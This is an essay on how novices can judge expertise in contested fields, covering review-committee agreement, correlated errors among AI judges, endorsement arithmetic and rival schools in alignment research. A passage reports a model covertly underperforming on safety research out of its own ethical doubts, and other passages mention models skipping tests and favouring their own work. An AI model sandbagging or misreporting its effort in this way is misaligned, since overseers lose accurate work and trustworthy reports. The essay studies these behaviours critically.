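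Chen, Mueller-Frank and Pai (2021), in *The Wisdom of the Crowd and Higher-Order Beliefs*, point out that the guarantee also requires stronger assumptions when there are more than two possible answers. For those cases, they propose asking people for their own probabilities and for the average probabilities they expect from others. This method still requires most people's information to be roughly independent, which Chen and colleagues say would be a poor assumption if everyone relied on the same few news sources.

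*Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) describes a related method that comes closer to identifying individual experts. It gives each forecast more weight the further it is from the average forecast the person expects from others. Someone who is 90 percent sure of a statement and expects an average of 60 percent gets three times the weight of someone who is 70 percent sure and expects the same average. In a test on 500 true-or-false statements from school science, with the combined forecasts adjusted to be more confident, the method beat a simple average by about 6 points on a 100-point accuracy scale. In a disputed field, though, it would also give a large weight to anyone with an extreme opinion who knows that others disagree.

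### How far machine learning reviewers agree

In both 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, had two separate committees review some of the same papers to measure how often expert judgments agree. The committees made opposite decisions on 25.9 percent of the shared papers in 2014 and 23.0 percent in 2021.

These figures make agreement look higher than it was, because both committees rejected most papers. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) calculate that if two committees had each accepted 23.5 percent of the 166 papers in the first experiment at random, they would still have agreed on about 64 percent of decisions. The committees agreed much less about which papers to accept. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) report in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* that the second committee rejected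 49.5 percent of the papers accepted by the first in the 2014 experiment, and 50.6 percent in the 2021 experiment. In 2021, each committee accepted about 23 of every hundred papers, but they had only about 11 of these in common.

The committees would have disagreed considerably more often if they had decided at random, so the reviewers did share some standards. But more discussion within each committee would not necessarily have resolved the disagreements between them. For 24 papers in the 2021 experiment, each committee was unanimous, but the two reached opposite decisions. An author who heard from only one of these committees would have had no sign that the decision was in doubt.

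*The Review Lottery* (2026) estimates how often two committees would disagree without needing a second committee. It runs simulations based on review records from 2017 to 2025 at ICLR, another large machine learning conference. With three reviewers on each simulated committee, the estimate for 2021 matches the disagreement NeurIPS observed that year. This supports using the simulation to measure disagreement, but neither the simulation nor the experiments can show which committee was right.

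Agreement may also rise without reviews getting better. If many reviewers consult the same language model, they will tend to make the same mistakes, and an experiment with two committees would record these shared mistakes as greater consistency. ICML, a third major conference, reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026) that 398 reviewers had broken rules on language model use after explicitly accepting them. The conference rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers. *APRES* (2026) found that AI review committees disagreed less often than the NeurIPS committees had, especially when the models came from the same family.

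### Panels of AI judges

Developers often use language models as judges of other models' answers, and some combine several judges in the hope that their mistakes will cancel out. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The answer chosen by most of 100 human annotators counted as correct. All nine judges were wrong together on 51 of the 1,000 items in the main dataset, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, compared with an expected 99.99 percent for independent judges.

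A formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent judges that would provide as much information as a panel whose errors are correlated. It divides the number of judges, *k*, by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *r* is the average correlation between their errors. Here *r* was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only about 2.6. Kohli also tried the Dawid-Skene model and a vote weighted by accuracy. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges.

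Better models do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from three different companies. Each was 91 to 93 percent accurate at choosing the better of two responses, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Adding five weaker models to six leading ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.88 to 3.83, but this more independent panel was slightly less accurate than a panel of the three leading models, at 91.5 percent against 93.3 percent.

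Shared errors also distort the ratings that AI judges give other models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer. The surprisingly popular method has not solved the problem, since *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) found that the method did no better than a majority vote among language models. The paper attributes this to language models having less of the systematic bias that the method corrects in people.

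Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges against a small set of trusted examples, which can reveal errors the judges share and help an analyst choose a voting rule. This is practical for tasks with verifiable answers, such as finding a bug that a test can confirm. For a task without a clear answer, such as deciding whether an alignment proposal is promising, someone must first choose whose answers count as correct. If those people share a mistaken assumption with the AI judges, the trusted examples will contain the same mistake.

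## Credentials, endorsements and interests as evidence of expertise

Most people who need an expert have no ratings to analyze, so they look at qualifications, ask around and notice who is paying. Goldman sorted the evidence available to a novice into five kinds: the arguments experts give, agreement from other experts, appraisals by people who assess experts (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and past track records. Pérez-González and Jiménez-Buedo (2023), in *Non experts*, point out that Goldman gave no rule for combining them. They also compare the list with Hugo Mercier's 2020 review of research on how people judge what others tell them. People already tend to ask whether a source has been right before, whether most others agree and whether the source has a reason to take care. Goldman's list is therefore close to common sense, but each item relies on something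 a disputed field may lack.

### Winning an argument

A novice watching two experts debate can see how well each answers the other, even though they usually can't tell whether the technical claims are true. Suppose Ana answers every piece of evidence Ben offers, but Ben can't answer hers. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority and thinks it gives the novice some reason to trust Ana, because the best explanation of her performance may be that she knows more. He gives much less weight to quick and smooth answers, which a coach can teach a witness to give.

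Anderson (2011) describes a version of this test that laypeople can apply without technical knowledge in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*. Someone who rejects evolution says that there are no fossils intermediate between one species and another. A paleontologist describes a series that runs from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, in which the hind limbs shrink and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The first person simply repeats that there are no such fossils. Anderson calls this "dialogic irrationality". But the person would have passed the test by replying, falsely, that two of the animals were reptiles.

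The test therefore catches only people who don't try to answer. Guerrero (2016), in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, adds that a good coach would train a speaker to respond confidently to every objection, even when the speaker has nothing to say, since the audience can't judge the content.

Judging a debate this way also assumes that both sides agree on what counts as an answer. Suppose an alignment researcher presents an experiment on current models, and a critic replies that it is no evidence about much more capable ones. People who think such experiments generalize will think the critic has dodged the evidence, while people who doubt it will think the critic has shown the evidence to be irrelevant. A novice can't judge who won without first taking a side on whether such experiments generalize.

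Winning an argument is even weaker evidence when the speaker is an AI system. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., June 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, found that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. A win is evidence of expertise only if speakers who lack the relevant knowledge win less often. If an AI system won 95 percent of debates on subjects it understood and 90 percent on subjects it did not, a win would be almost no evidence that it understood the subject. Its arguments could still be valuable to someone able to check them step by step, which a novice by definition cannot do.

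### The arithmetic of endorsement

A novice can also ask what other experts think of a candidate. How much their approval should count depends on how they arrived at it. Its effect is easiest to calculate using odds, the chance that the candidate is a real expert divided by the chance that they are not. An endorsement multiplies these odds by the share of real experts the endorser approves, divided by the share of pretenders the endorser approves. If an endorser approves 60 percent of real experts and 20 percent of pretenders, their endorsement triples the odds.

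If ten such endorsers judge independently, their endorsements together multiply the odds by 3^10, or 59,049. Suppose instead that only one of them, Maria, assessed the candidate and the other nine copied her. Once she approved, they would approve too, whether she was right or wrong. Their approval therefore adds no evidence, and all ten endorsements together multiply the odds by only 3.

Goldman proved the general point for any claim H that two people, X and Y, both believe:

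P(X and Y believe H | H true) / P(X and Y believe H | H false) = [P(X believes H | H true) / P(X believes H | H false)] × [P(Y believes H | X does, H true) / P(Y believes H | X does, H false)]

The last fraction measures what Y's agreement adds to X's. It equals 1 if Y follows X blindly, but also if Y follows X only 80 percent of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether X is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

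Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. Y might have run a separate experiment, or listened to X's reasons and looked for flaws that X had missed. Suppose each of the nine others separately reviews Maria's reasons, and agrees 90 percent of the time when she is right and 60 percent when she is wrong. Each agreement then multiplies the odds that she is right by 1.5. The table shows the results for a candidate who starts with odds of 1 to 1,000.

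| What the nine others did | Odds multiplied by | Chance that the candidate is a real expert |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the candidate independently | 59,049 | 98.3% |
| Went over Maria's reasons and caught some mistakes | 115 | 10.3% |
| Copied Maria | 3 | 0.3% |

A novice who sees only a list of ten names cannot tell which row applies. For the same reason, the larger side in a dispute may not have the better evidence. Goldman would not advise a novice to side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary biologists, because he thinks creationists depend more heavily on the leaders of their movement.

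Experts who rely on the same evidence are not necessarily copying each other. In *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Alves and Posselt give the example of two specialists who separately read the same new book and accept its conclusion. Each uses their own expertise to judge the book, so hearing from both is better than hearing from one.

### When a copied opinion counts

Coady (2007), in *When experts disagree*, replied that agreement can count as evidence even when the people who agree are not independent. He argued that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption and that the supporting examples are unconvincing, and he gave a qualified defense of siding with the majority of experts. He found some truth in Goldman's principle, which he explained with economists' work on information cascades. In a cascade, people follow the choices of others even when their own information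 points the other way, so later choices add little information.

Barnett's *Belief Dependence* explains one way a copied opinion can count as evidence, an idea from a 2013 paper by Lackey. Anna and Beth are equally good at logic but give different answers to an exam question, and Chad copies Beth. If Chad would have copied anyone, his answer is worthless as evidence. But if he first made sure that Beth was good at logic, his choice is evidence about Beth, even though he never looked at the question.

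A copied endorsement can add a lot of evidence. Suppose half of all endorsers are careful and approve 90 percent of real experts and 10 percent of pretenders. The other half are careless and approve 30 percent of everybody. If Maria endorses a candidate and a novice can't tell which kind of endorser she is, the novice should multiply the odds that the candidate is a real expert by 3, as before. Then Chad, who knows nothing about the candidate, copies her endorsement. If he copies careful endorsers 80 percent of the time and careless ones 20 percent, the two endorsements together multiply the odds by about 5.6. More people like Chad, each checking Maria separately, would raise this figure further, but never above 9, the multiplier the novice would use for Maria's endorsement alone if he knew she was careful.

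Goldman's formula still holds in this example, because Chad is more likely to copy Maria when she is right (65 percent of the time) than when she is wrong (35 percent). Support from people who never examined the candidate is still some evidence of expertise if they can recognize a careful judge. That ability is hard to establish in a field without agreed standards, because its members disagree about which judges are careful.

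Even when people haven't copied each other, their agreement may add no evidence. Barnett imagines that Dawn tells the sex of chickens from their head movements, while millions of other people use the way the birds strut. Both methods are right 90 percent of the time, and nobody misapplies them. If Dawn says that a chicken is female and the millions say it is male, the two answers deserve equal confidence, because once one person has used the strutting method, everyone else who uses it is certain to agree. Barnett's rule is that agreement adds nothing if it was entirely predictable. Wright (2024), in *The Value of Independence between Experts*, similarly compares consulting ten identical experts who decide separately to checking the same evidence ten times.

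Ten copies of one AI model are almost like ten identical experts, so praise from all ten is little more evidence than praise from one. Praise from different models is somewhat stronger evidence, but Kohli's panel of nine AI judges was equivalent to only about two independent ones. If each model's approval multiplied the odds of expertise by 3, nine independent models would multiply them by 19,683, while two would multiply them by only 9. The developer's staff know the system better than most outsiders, and their praise is evidence if they would have noticed and reported poor work. But they often share ideas about what good work looks like, so praise from a hundred employees may be little more evidence than praise from a few.

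Independence alone does not make a group reliable. Wright examines a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that agreement among experts is better evidence when they decide more autonomously. The proof assumes that a more autonomous group and a less autonomous one are equally likely to agree on a claim when it is true. If they are equally likely to agree on it when it is false, the less autonomous group's agreement is better evidence. Wright thinks autonomy is valuable because it helps a group use more of its members' different skills and knowledge to criticize a claim. A panel of AI models from several companies would have this advantage only if the models detected different flaws.

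### Who issues the credentials

Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement. Examiners certify students who have mastered what the examiners consider the fundamental methods and basic facts. A credential is therefore good evidence of expertise if the examiners are right about both. If specialists dispute both, a credential mainly shows which side trained the candidate.

Anderson relies on credentials more than Goldman does. She ranks people in eight steps. The lower five run from laypeople, through science graduates and researchers in other fields, to people with doctorates in the field itself. The top three are active researchers, researchers whose work others in the field build on, and the field's leaders, who have won major prizes or developed methods that became standard. The weight of a person's testimony rises most steeply over these three. Anderson also tells laypeople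 to look for dishonesty, such as faked data, and for evasion of criticism, such as announcing results to the press before other experts have seen them.

In Anderson's main example, climate change, these checks give a clear answer that anyone can find with a web search. A 2004 survey of scientific papers found that 75 percent endorsed or assumed human-caused warming, 25 percent took no position and none rejected it. But Anderson's top steps depend on the field's own members, who decide whose findings to build on and who deserves a prize. In a field without agreed standards, these honors may show only which approach is popular. Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until there is a consensus. That is reasonable for someone who is merely curious, but a regulator deciding whether a company may release an AI system can't avoid the decision by waiting, and so has to act on somebody's advice.

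Guerrero describes simpler ways credentials can mislead. An organization can hand them out to anyone who pays, and an industry can set up journals to support the conclusions it prefers. An expert can also present a qualification in one subject as evidence of competence in another when outsiders can't tell the two subjects apart.

Benchmark scores are an AI system's nearest equivalent to a diploma. A high score on a set of programming problems is good evidence that a system can solve similar ones. Using that score as evidence that the system can judge whether an alignment proposal is promising would be the kind of substitution Guerrero warns about, because an outsider may not see that the two abilities are different. A benchmark of alignment research itself would avoid this problem, but someone would have to grade the answers, and on fuzzy tasks the score would show how well the system satisfied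 those graders. When the developer designs the tests and reports the results, it also has a financial interest in high scores.

### Experts with something to gain

Financial interests are among the easier things for a novice to check. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those funded by drug companies. The companies may have studied more promising drugs, so the gap does not prove that they distorted their results. But a reader who knows no pharmacology can still see that company-funded studies rarely reached unfavorable conclusions.

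This comparison was possible because some of the studies had no company backing. Goldman is more worried about biases that affect a whole field, such as a habit of overstating results to attract funding. Novices have trouble detecting these biases because everyone qualified to confirm a result shares the motive to exaggerate it.

Guerrero thinks earlier writers understated the problem of interests, and concentrates on cases in which an expert may gain from misleading a person who knows much less. The person then has four separate questions to answer:

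- Is this person an expert at all?
- Are they more expert than a rival?
- Do they believe that what they are saying is the truest thing they can say?
- Is this particular statement likely to be accurate?

Credentials help answer the first two questions but reveal very little about sincerity. Disclosing interests is useful, but people often already know them. Most customers, for example, know that a mechanic earns money from repairs. Experts also want prestige and influence, which seldom appear on a disclosure form.

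Guerrero finds more promise in giving experts a stake in being right. The officials who prepared a Chinese airline's computers for the year 2000 were on one of its planes when the new year began, so they had a strong reason to make sure the systems worked. Such arrangements work only if outsiders can observe the outcome. Guerrero also suggests a public database of experts' qualifications, past successes and lapses in honesty, from which courts or journalists could pick experts at random rather than choose those who suit them. Random selection would help less in a field whose experts all have the same bias.

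A company that sells an AI system profits if people believe it is competent and safe. Customers can correct some exaggerations, because they soon notice when the system's code does not run. They are much less likely to notice subtle errors in its alignment research, so the company has a weaker commercial incentive to be accurate about that work. The human researchers who might judge the system also have a stake, since their jobs and reputations may depend on whether an AI can do their work. A novice who discounted everyone with something to gain might therefore have no one to consult.

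Goldman thought that track records might be a novice's best evidence, because anyone can eventually check some claims that only specialists can assess today, such as the date of a predicted eclipse. Guerrero notes that no such record is available when a field is too young or has no widely accepted standard of success. A preparadigmatic field can have both problems.

### The case for giving up

Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues that philosophers should stop trying to solve the novice/expert problem. Levy agrees that Goldman's five kinds of evidence are relevant and that people use them, but thinks novices can't use them to settle a lasting dispute because doing so takes expertise they lack.

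People who deny climate change often admit that most climate scientists disagree with them, but attribute this to groupthink. To rule that out, a novice would have to know how much scientists in that field should rely on one another. Scientists always depend on colleagues' results, and the right amount of reliance varies even between branches of one discipline. Credentials do not settle the matter either, because the doubters recruited Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences. The doubters also accuse climate scientists of having financial motives of their own, and claim that the temperature records have been manipulated.

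Philosophers call experts who pass judgment on questions outside their own field "epistemic trespassers", and usually consider them unreliable. Levy argues that a novice who tries to settle a dispute between experts is doing much the same thing with even less training. On this view, the five kinds of evidence only extend trust that a person already has. People who use credentials to find experts rely on universities and journals they already trust, so the same reasoning leads them to reliable experts if those institutions are reliable and to unreliable ones if they are not. Similarly, Lackey points out that people raised in insular groups test new beliefs against what the group taught them, so even careful reflection tends to confirm its teaching.

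Anderson's climate example fits Levy's account fairly well. Anderson starts with Wikipedia, which she considers reasonable because its editors correct errors and require published sources. A reader who distrusted Wikipedia would make little progress with her method. Levy concludes that changing people's surroundings, for instance by making reliable news sources more prominent, would be better than giving them more advice.

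This argument is more convincing about choosing between two well-qualified experts than about ruling people out. A novice can safely give less weight to someone who has faked data or ignores every objection, and Levy accepts that such checks filter out some bad testimony. But Levy's main examples come from established sciences, where people have some reliable institutions to trust, and alignment research has fewer of these. Someone who trusts an AI developer may extend that trust to its researchers and then to the model they praise, while someone who trusts the developer's critics will reach the opposite conclusion by the same method.

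### A model's statements about its aims

Guerrero's question about sincerity is especially hard to answer about an AI system. If a user asks a model whether it is trying to do good research, it will probably answer yes. That answer is evidence only if a model with other aims would be less likely to give it, and developers usually train their models to describe themselves as honest and helpful. If a model with the intended aims answered yes 99 percent of the time and a model with different aims did so 95 percent of the time, a yes would multiply the odds that the model has the intended aims by only 1.04. The model would then be close to a non-discriminating reflector of its developer, and asking it again, or asking more copies, would add almost no evidence.

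A statement is worth more if training did not encourage it or if someone can check it. For example, if a model reports that it tends to skip tests near the end of a long task, an investigator can look for the skipped tests. An admission of unwanted aims also deserves more attention than a routine assurance, since training usually discourages it. But it is not conclusive, because models can produce such admissions by imitating stories about dangerous machines.

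A model that can do good work and says it is willing to may still not try equally hard at every task. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did weaker work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI called the work safety research, and about 16 percent when OpenAI called it research on making models more capable. OpenAI associated the drop with the model's ethical doubts about the work but did not find the exact cause.

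A high benchmark score shows what an AI system can do when it tries, but not whether it will try as hard at alignment research, so anyone assessing it as a researcher has to test its ability and effort separately. OpenAI could measure the difference because its tasks had items to grade and came in matched versions. If a system produced a disappointing analysis of a conceptual problem, it would be much harder to tell whether it had held back or done its best, and assessors might disagree about whether the analysis was disappointing.

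## Schools that certify their own members

In a disputed field, people who assess research usually learn their standards from a school, a group of researchers who share assumptions about what counts as good work and endorse one another. Senior members set the standards, teach students to meet them and certify those who succeed. Some of those students go on to teach and examine others. Medical schools work in much the same way, but if one taught useless treatments, outsiders could eventually see that its patients were not recovering. Without such a check, a certificate shows only that its holder meets the school's standards, which could be wrong for generations even if everyone in the school were honest.

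### Cognitive islands

*Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers* (Nguyen, 2020) calls a subject a *cognitive island* if only people who are already experts in it can recognize and rate its experts. Such a subject has no test that outsiders can apply, and no link to another subject that has one. Particle physics is not an island, because even though most people can't judge a particle physicist's work, they can see that nuclear reactors run, and the engineers who build reactors rely on particle physics. Nguyen's most likely candidates for cognitive islands are morality and aesthetics.

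Nguyen calls a subject a "cognitive swamp" if outside tests exist but are very hard to use, and suggests that high-end finance was one before the mortgage crash. Alignment research is probably closer to a swamp than an island. Millions of people can tell whether a chatbot follows instructions, which provides some check on the methods used to train it. Claims about much more capable systems have no comparable check yet.

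The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued in 2007 that moral experts are useless as advisers, because novices cannot identify them and other experts do not need them. Nguyen replies that most people who want advice are neither complete novices nor perfect experts. A student may repeatedly find, after some thought, that an adviser's arguments are better than their own. The student then has a reason to rate the adviser more highly, even though the two began by disagreeing.

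But the student is still using their own judgment to decide which arguments are better. If that judgment is mostly sound, they will choose good advisers, who will improve it. A student whose judgment is mostly unsound will choose bad advisers and become a worse judge. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber and stresses that it can happen without laziness or bad faith.

A small difference at the start can therefore become a large one. Suppose two schools give opposite answers to nine yes-or-no questions, and one school is right about all nine. Two students each trust the school that shares more of their opinions, and each year they adopt its answer to one more question. If one student starts with five right answers and the other with four, after four years the first will have nine and the second will have none.

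Trusting everyone equally would avoid this trap, but it may not spread true beliefs. In computer models by Bert Baumgaertner, which Nguyen cites, it did so only if the more confident people were also more often correct. Otherwise it spread the most deeply entrenched beliefs.

Someone on an island may still be lucky enough to start with good judgment and find a real expert. But Nguyen thinks it is impossible to create what he calls a public license, a way of rating experts that people on every side accept. A regulator needs something like one, because it must be able to defend its decisions to people who trust different schools.

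### Ranking people by endorsements

One apparent solution is to ask researchers whom they respect and give more weight to the answers of people who are themselves respected. Google's PageRank algorithm ranks web pages on this principle, and some alignment researchers think people in their field already rank one another this way informally.

Suppose School A has six members and School B has four. Each person endorses everyone else in their own school and nobody in the other. An analyst divides 100 points among the ten people, and in each round everyone passes on all their points in equal shares to the people they endorse. If each member of A starts with 10 points, each gives 2 points to five colleagues and gets 10 back, so their scores don't change. Scores also stay the same if each member of A starts with 15 points and each member of B with 2.5. Points never move between the schools, so each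 school's total remains whatever the analyst chose at the start.

PageRank deals with this by having everyone pass on only part of their score, typically 85 percent, and sharing the rest equally among everybody. The schools' totals then depend on how many members each school has instead of on the starting scores.

| Situation | School A's points | School B's points |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone passes on all their points | Same as at the start | Same as at the start |
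| Everyone passes on 85 percent | 60 | 40 |
| The same, after A recruits ten more members | 80 | 20 |
| The same with the original ten, but one member of A also endorses one member of B | 52 | 48 |

Another common method sets each person's new score to the sum of their endorsers' scores. Every round then multiplies the scores in A by five and those in B by three. After ten rounds, a member of A has about 165 times the score of a member of B, only because A has two more people.

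The table's last row shows that School A loses 8 points for a single generous endorsement. If members know that a ranking works this way, they have a reason not to praise outsiders, though it may not be their only reason. Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles*, distinguishes groups that merely fail to hear outside voices from groups that actively discredit them. Both kinds of group would produce the same endorsements, but reading the other school's work is much more likely to help people who have never come across it than people who have learned to discredit it.

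### Psychoanalytic institutes

Psychoanalysis is a well-documented example of a profession that certified its own members. Kirsner's *Life Among the Analysts* draws on interviews with more than 150 American analysts and on the histories of institutes in New York, Boston, Chicago and Los Angeles. To qualify, a candidate had to undergo analysis with a training analyst, a senior practitioner chosen by the institute. Candidates also took courses and treated patients under supervision, but many analysts considered the personal analysis the real training. It took place in private, so outsiders could not examine what candidates learned from it.

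Training analysts had prestige and a steady supply of candidates as patients. Newly qualified analysts mostly worked in private practice and depended on senior colleagues for referrals, so an analyst who criticized the local leaders could lose income. Kirsner found that the question of who could be a training analyst was central to the conflicts in all four institutes. He argues that the institutes claimed far more knowledge than they had, and that the "anointment" of new analysts by established ones made up for the difference.

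The London institute was unusual in teaching two rival schools, Anna Freud's and Melanie Klein's. After about two years of analysis, candidates could choose either school's courses. Kirsner repeats a report that, in Anna Freud's experience, they always chose their own analyst's school. She thought they were identifying with the analyst more than judging the theories. But she was not a neutral observer, since one of the schools was her own, and some candidates may have picked an analyst whose school they already preferred.

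The American Psychoanalytic Association also restricted who could train, largely limiting clinical training to physicians until it settled a lawsuit in 1988. Waivers were few and hard to get. Jaffe (2019), in *APsaA Apology to Non Medical Psychoanalysts*, says that the association had a near monopoly on training in the United States. Jaffe, the first psychologist to become its president, acknowledged in the apology that the association had devalued other professions' expertise.

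Research on patients gives little support to the idea that therapists need medical degrees. *The effectiveness of psychotherapy. The Consumer Reports study* discusses a large survey in which psychologists, psychiatrists and social workers were equally effective. The survey is only suggestive, because it covered psychotherapy in general and did not assign patients to therapists at random.

Outside evidence gives more support to the treatment itself. *The Neurobiological Underpinnings of Psychoanalytic Theory and Therapy*, a favorable review, reports that psychoanalytic therapy works as well as other therapies and that its benefits may last longer and grow after treatment ends. *Psychotherapy Works* describes an analysis of 25 long-term comparisons, which found no difference in how long benefits lasted between psychodynamic therapies (the broader family that grew out of psychoanalysis) and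 other therapies. Both findings could be true if patients also keep improving after other treatments. The institutes were therefore teaching something that helps people, but these results do not show that their theories explain why, or that their graduates have a skill that therapists from rival schools lack.

The association later decided to hand certification and accreditation to separate bodies and make both optional. Some members had considered the old standards inflexible, while others thought them appropriately rigorous. Under the plan, as Rao and Powell describe it in *From the Board on Professional Standards*, institutes that joined the new accrediting body would initially follow the association's existing standards and would still need certified analysts to train their candidates. Legal separation therefore does not prevent an examiner from applying all of a school's assumptions.

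Economics has schools too, but they have more in common. Nguyen suggests that libertarians and progressives may agree on who counts as an economist but trust different ones. Economists also have evidence outside any school's control, such as prices and unemployment figures, although they may disagree about what caused a change. Outsiders can thus use membership in the profession to rule out some impostors, but not to decide which school to believe.

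### The schools of alignment research

No single institute controls entry to alignment research, and people move between its groups. But its researchers fall into clusters with different ideas of progress. One list from within the field names Nate Soares, Paul Christiano, Jan Leike, Dan Hendrycks and David Bau as representatives of five clusters. The table simplifies their approaches, and many researchers combine several.

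| Approach | Associated researcher | What counts as progress |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of agents | Soares | A clearer account of what goals and agency are, which would apply to systems far more capable than today's |
| Worst-case theory | Christiano | A method for which nobody can describe a plausible way to fail |
| Work on current models | Leike | A way of training or supervising models that works now and can improve as models do |
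| Safety measurement | Hendrycks | A better score on a test of safety, beyond what greater general ability would produce |
| Interpretability | Bau | Finding the part of a network that causes a behavior, and changing the behavior by altering that part |

A good result in one row can count for little in another. Supervising today's models more accurately is progress by the standards of the third row, but a worst-case theorist may reply that it is easy to describe a future model that would fool the same supervisors. In one public discussion, a participant wondered how far the field agrees about what good research is, and could think of relatively few results that even they considered progress.

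The researcher who listed the five clusters proposed a way to compare them based on Kuhn's account, in which a paradigm wins support by solving problems that people with different approaches already consider important. Alignment researchers should find out which problems the other clusters care about and solve them with their own methods. On this view, researchers in a young field should spend less effort explaining their assumptions to everyone and more producing work that impresses skeptics.

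In a separate debate about measuring progress, another researcher argued that agreement is the wrong target. Great scientists have often relied on their own judgment when colleagues disagreed, and nobody could have listed in advance the problems that Darwin's theory would solve. Science works because observations can overturn a consensus. If newcomers learn to satisfy a measure that established researchers chose, they may stop noticing its faults.

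Others replied that observations can do this only where results are easy to check. If only people who already understand alignment can tell whether an idea worked, a newcomer who ignores the consensus still has to rely on somebody's judgment, even if only their own. Both sides have a point, but about different people. A researcher with a promising but unpopular idea should probably keep working on it, but an outsider who has to choose an adviser today can't tell that researcher from the many others whose unpopular ideas are wrong.

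### AI systems that learn a school's standards

Training can give an AI system a school's standards. Suppose a developer asks researchers from one school to compare pairs of alignment proposals, and trains a model to write the kind they prefer. If the researchers overrate experiments on current models, the model will learn to propose such experiments. High marks from the same researchers would then show that the training had worked, but not that the proposals were good. If the developer used the model to grade the next model's proposals, the school's standards could persist after the researchers had left.

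Models can also favor their own work when they act as judges. In experiments published in 2024, GPT-4 and Llama 2, both now old, rated their own summaries above others that people considered equally good. Models that learned to recognize their own writing more accurately also favored it more strongly. Using another company's model as the judge would remove only part of the bias, because even the leading models make many of the same errors.

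This bias is hard to measure without knowing the right answers, because a model that prefers its own work may be correct. Suppose a model chooses its own answer over a rival's in 70 of 100 comparisons. If tests show that its answer was better in 60 of them, it favored its own work. On a fuzzy task, one school's reviewers might prefer the model's answer in 75 comparisons and conclude that the model slightly underrates its own work, while another school's reviewers might prefer it in only 40 and conclude that the model is badly biased.

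### Evidence that crosses between schools

Praise from a rival can be worth much more than praise from a colleague. Suppose School A's reviewers approve 95 percent of their own school's sound work and 80 percent of its unsound work. Their approval multiplies the odds that a piece of work is sound by only about 1.2. If School B's reviewers approve 20 percent of A's sound work and 2 percent of its unsound work, their approval multiplies the odds by 10. But this advantage would disappear if B's reviewers were responding only to technical difficulty, and approved 20 percent of both kinds. An outsider should ask rivals what they think a result has established, as well as whether they admire it. (Whether someone can explain a rival school's position convincingly is a separate test.)

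Rivals can also agree on a test before anyone knows the result. In an auditing game, one team plants a hidden flaw in a model and other teams try to find it. Supporters think the success rate could measure progress for years. Skeptics reply that even finding every planted flaw would not show that auditors can find flaws that arise naturally, especially in a system that is trying to hide them.

The two sides could therefore write down in advance how much each result would change their minds. If the skeptics say no score would change their view, an outsider learns before paying for the game that it can't settle the dispute. The skeptics might instead accept a harder version, in which the flaw arises during ordinary training and the auditors don't know whether there is one. Somebody would still need an independent way to establish that the flaw was there.

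A third kind of evidence comes from experts who change sides. Bennington (2020) argues in *On the Epistemic Significance of Expert Conversion* that a change of mind can add weight to an expert's testimony if it seems to result from evidence rather than bias. One example is Richard Muller, a physicist who had doubted climate change but came to accept that the world is warming and that humans are the main cause. A change is more persuasive when the expert has something to lose, as an analyst who depended on colleagues for referrals would have had.

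But apparent sacrifices can be misleading. Other scientists criticized the astronomer Avi Loeb for suggesting that an object in the solar system might be part of an alien spacecraft. His willingness to risk his reputation might suggest strong evidence, but Bennington notes that a desire for fame could also explain it. Loeb may not even have changed his mind. An alignment researcher who joins an AI company after criticizing its methods may likewise be drawn by a higher salary and access to better models. Someone who gives up such a job to join the critics is more plausibly acting against their own interest, though they may also gain a public audience.

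Outsiders also need to count moves between schools in both directions. If three of School A's 60 members move to School B and two of B's 40 move to A, B has gained more converts. But each school has lost 5 percent of its members, so these moves give no reason to prefer either. People tend to hear only about the most famous converts, and each school has a reason to publicize those it gained.

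## Contributing to a field and speaking its language

Schools teach their members a way of talking as well as a way of working, and outsiders usually hear the talk first. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans argue that people can learn the two separately. *Contributory expertise* is the ability to do a field's work and add to it. *Interactional expertise* is fluency in the field's technical talk, which a person can gain without doing its work. *The Third Wave of Science Studies* (Collins and Evans, 2002) was the first publication to use the term "interactional expertise", which came from Collins's years among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, faint ripples in space and time. By the late 1990s he could discuss their work with them fluently, although he had never built a detector or done their calculations.

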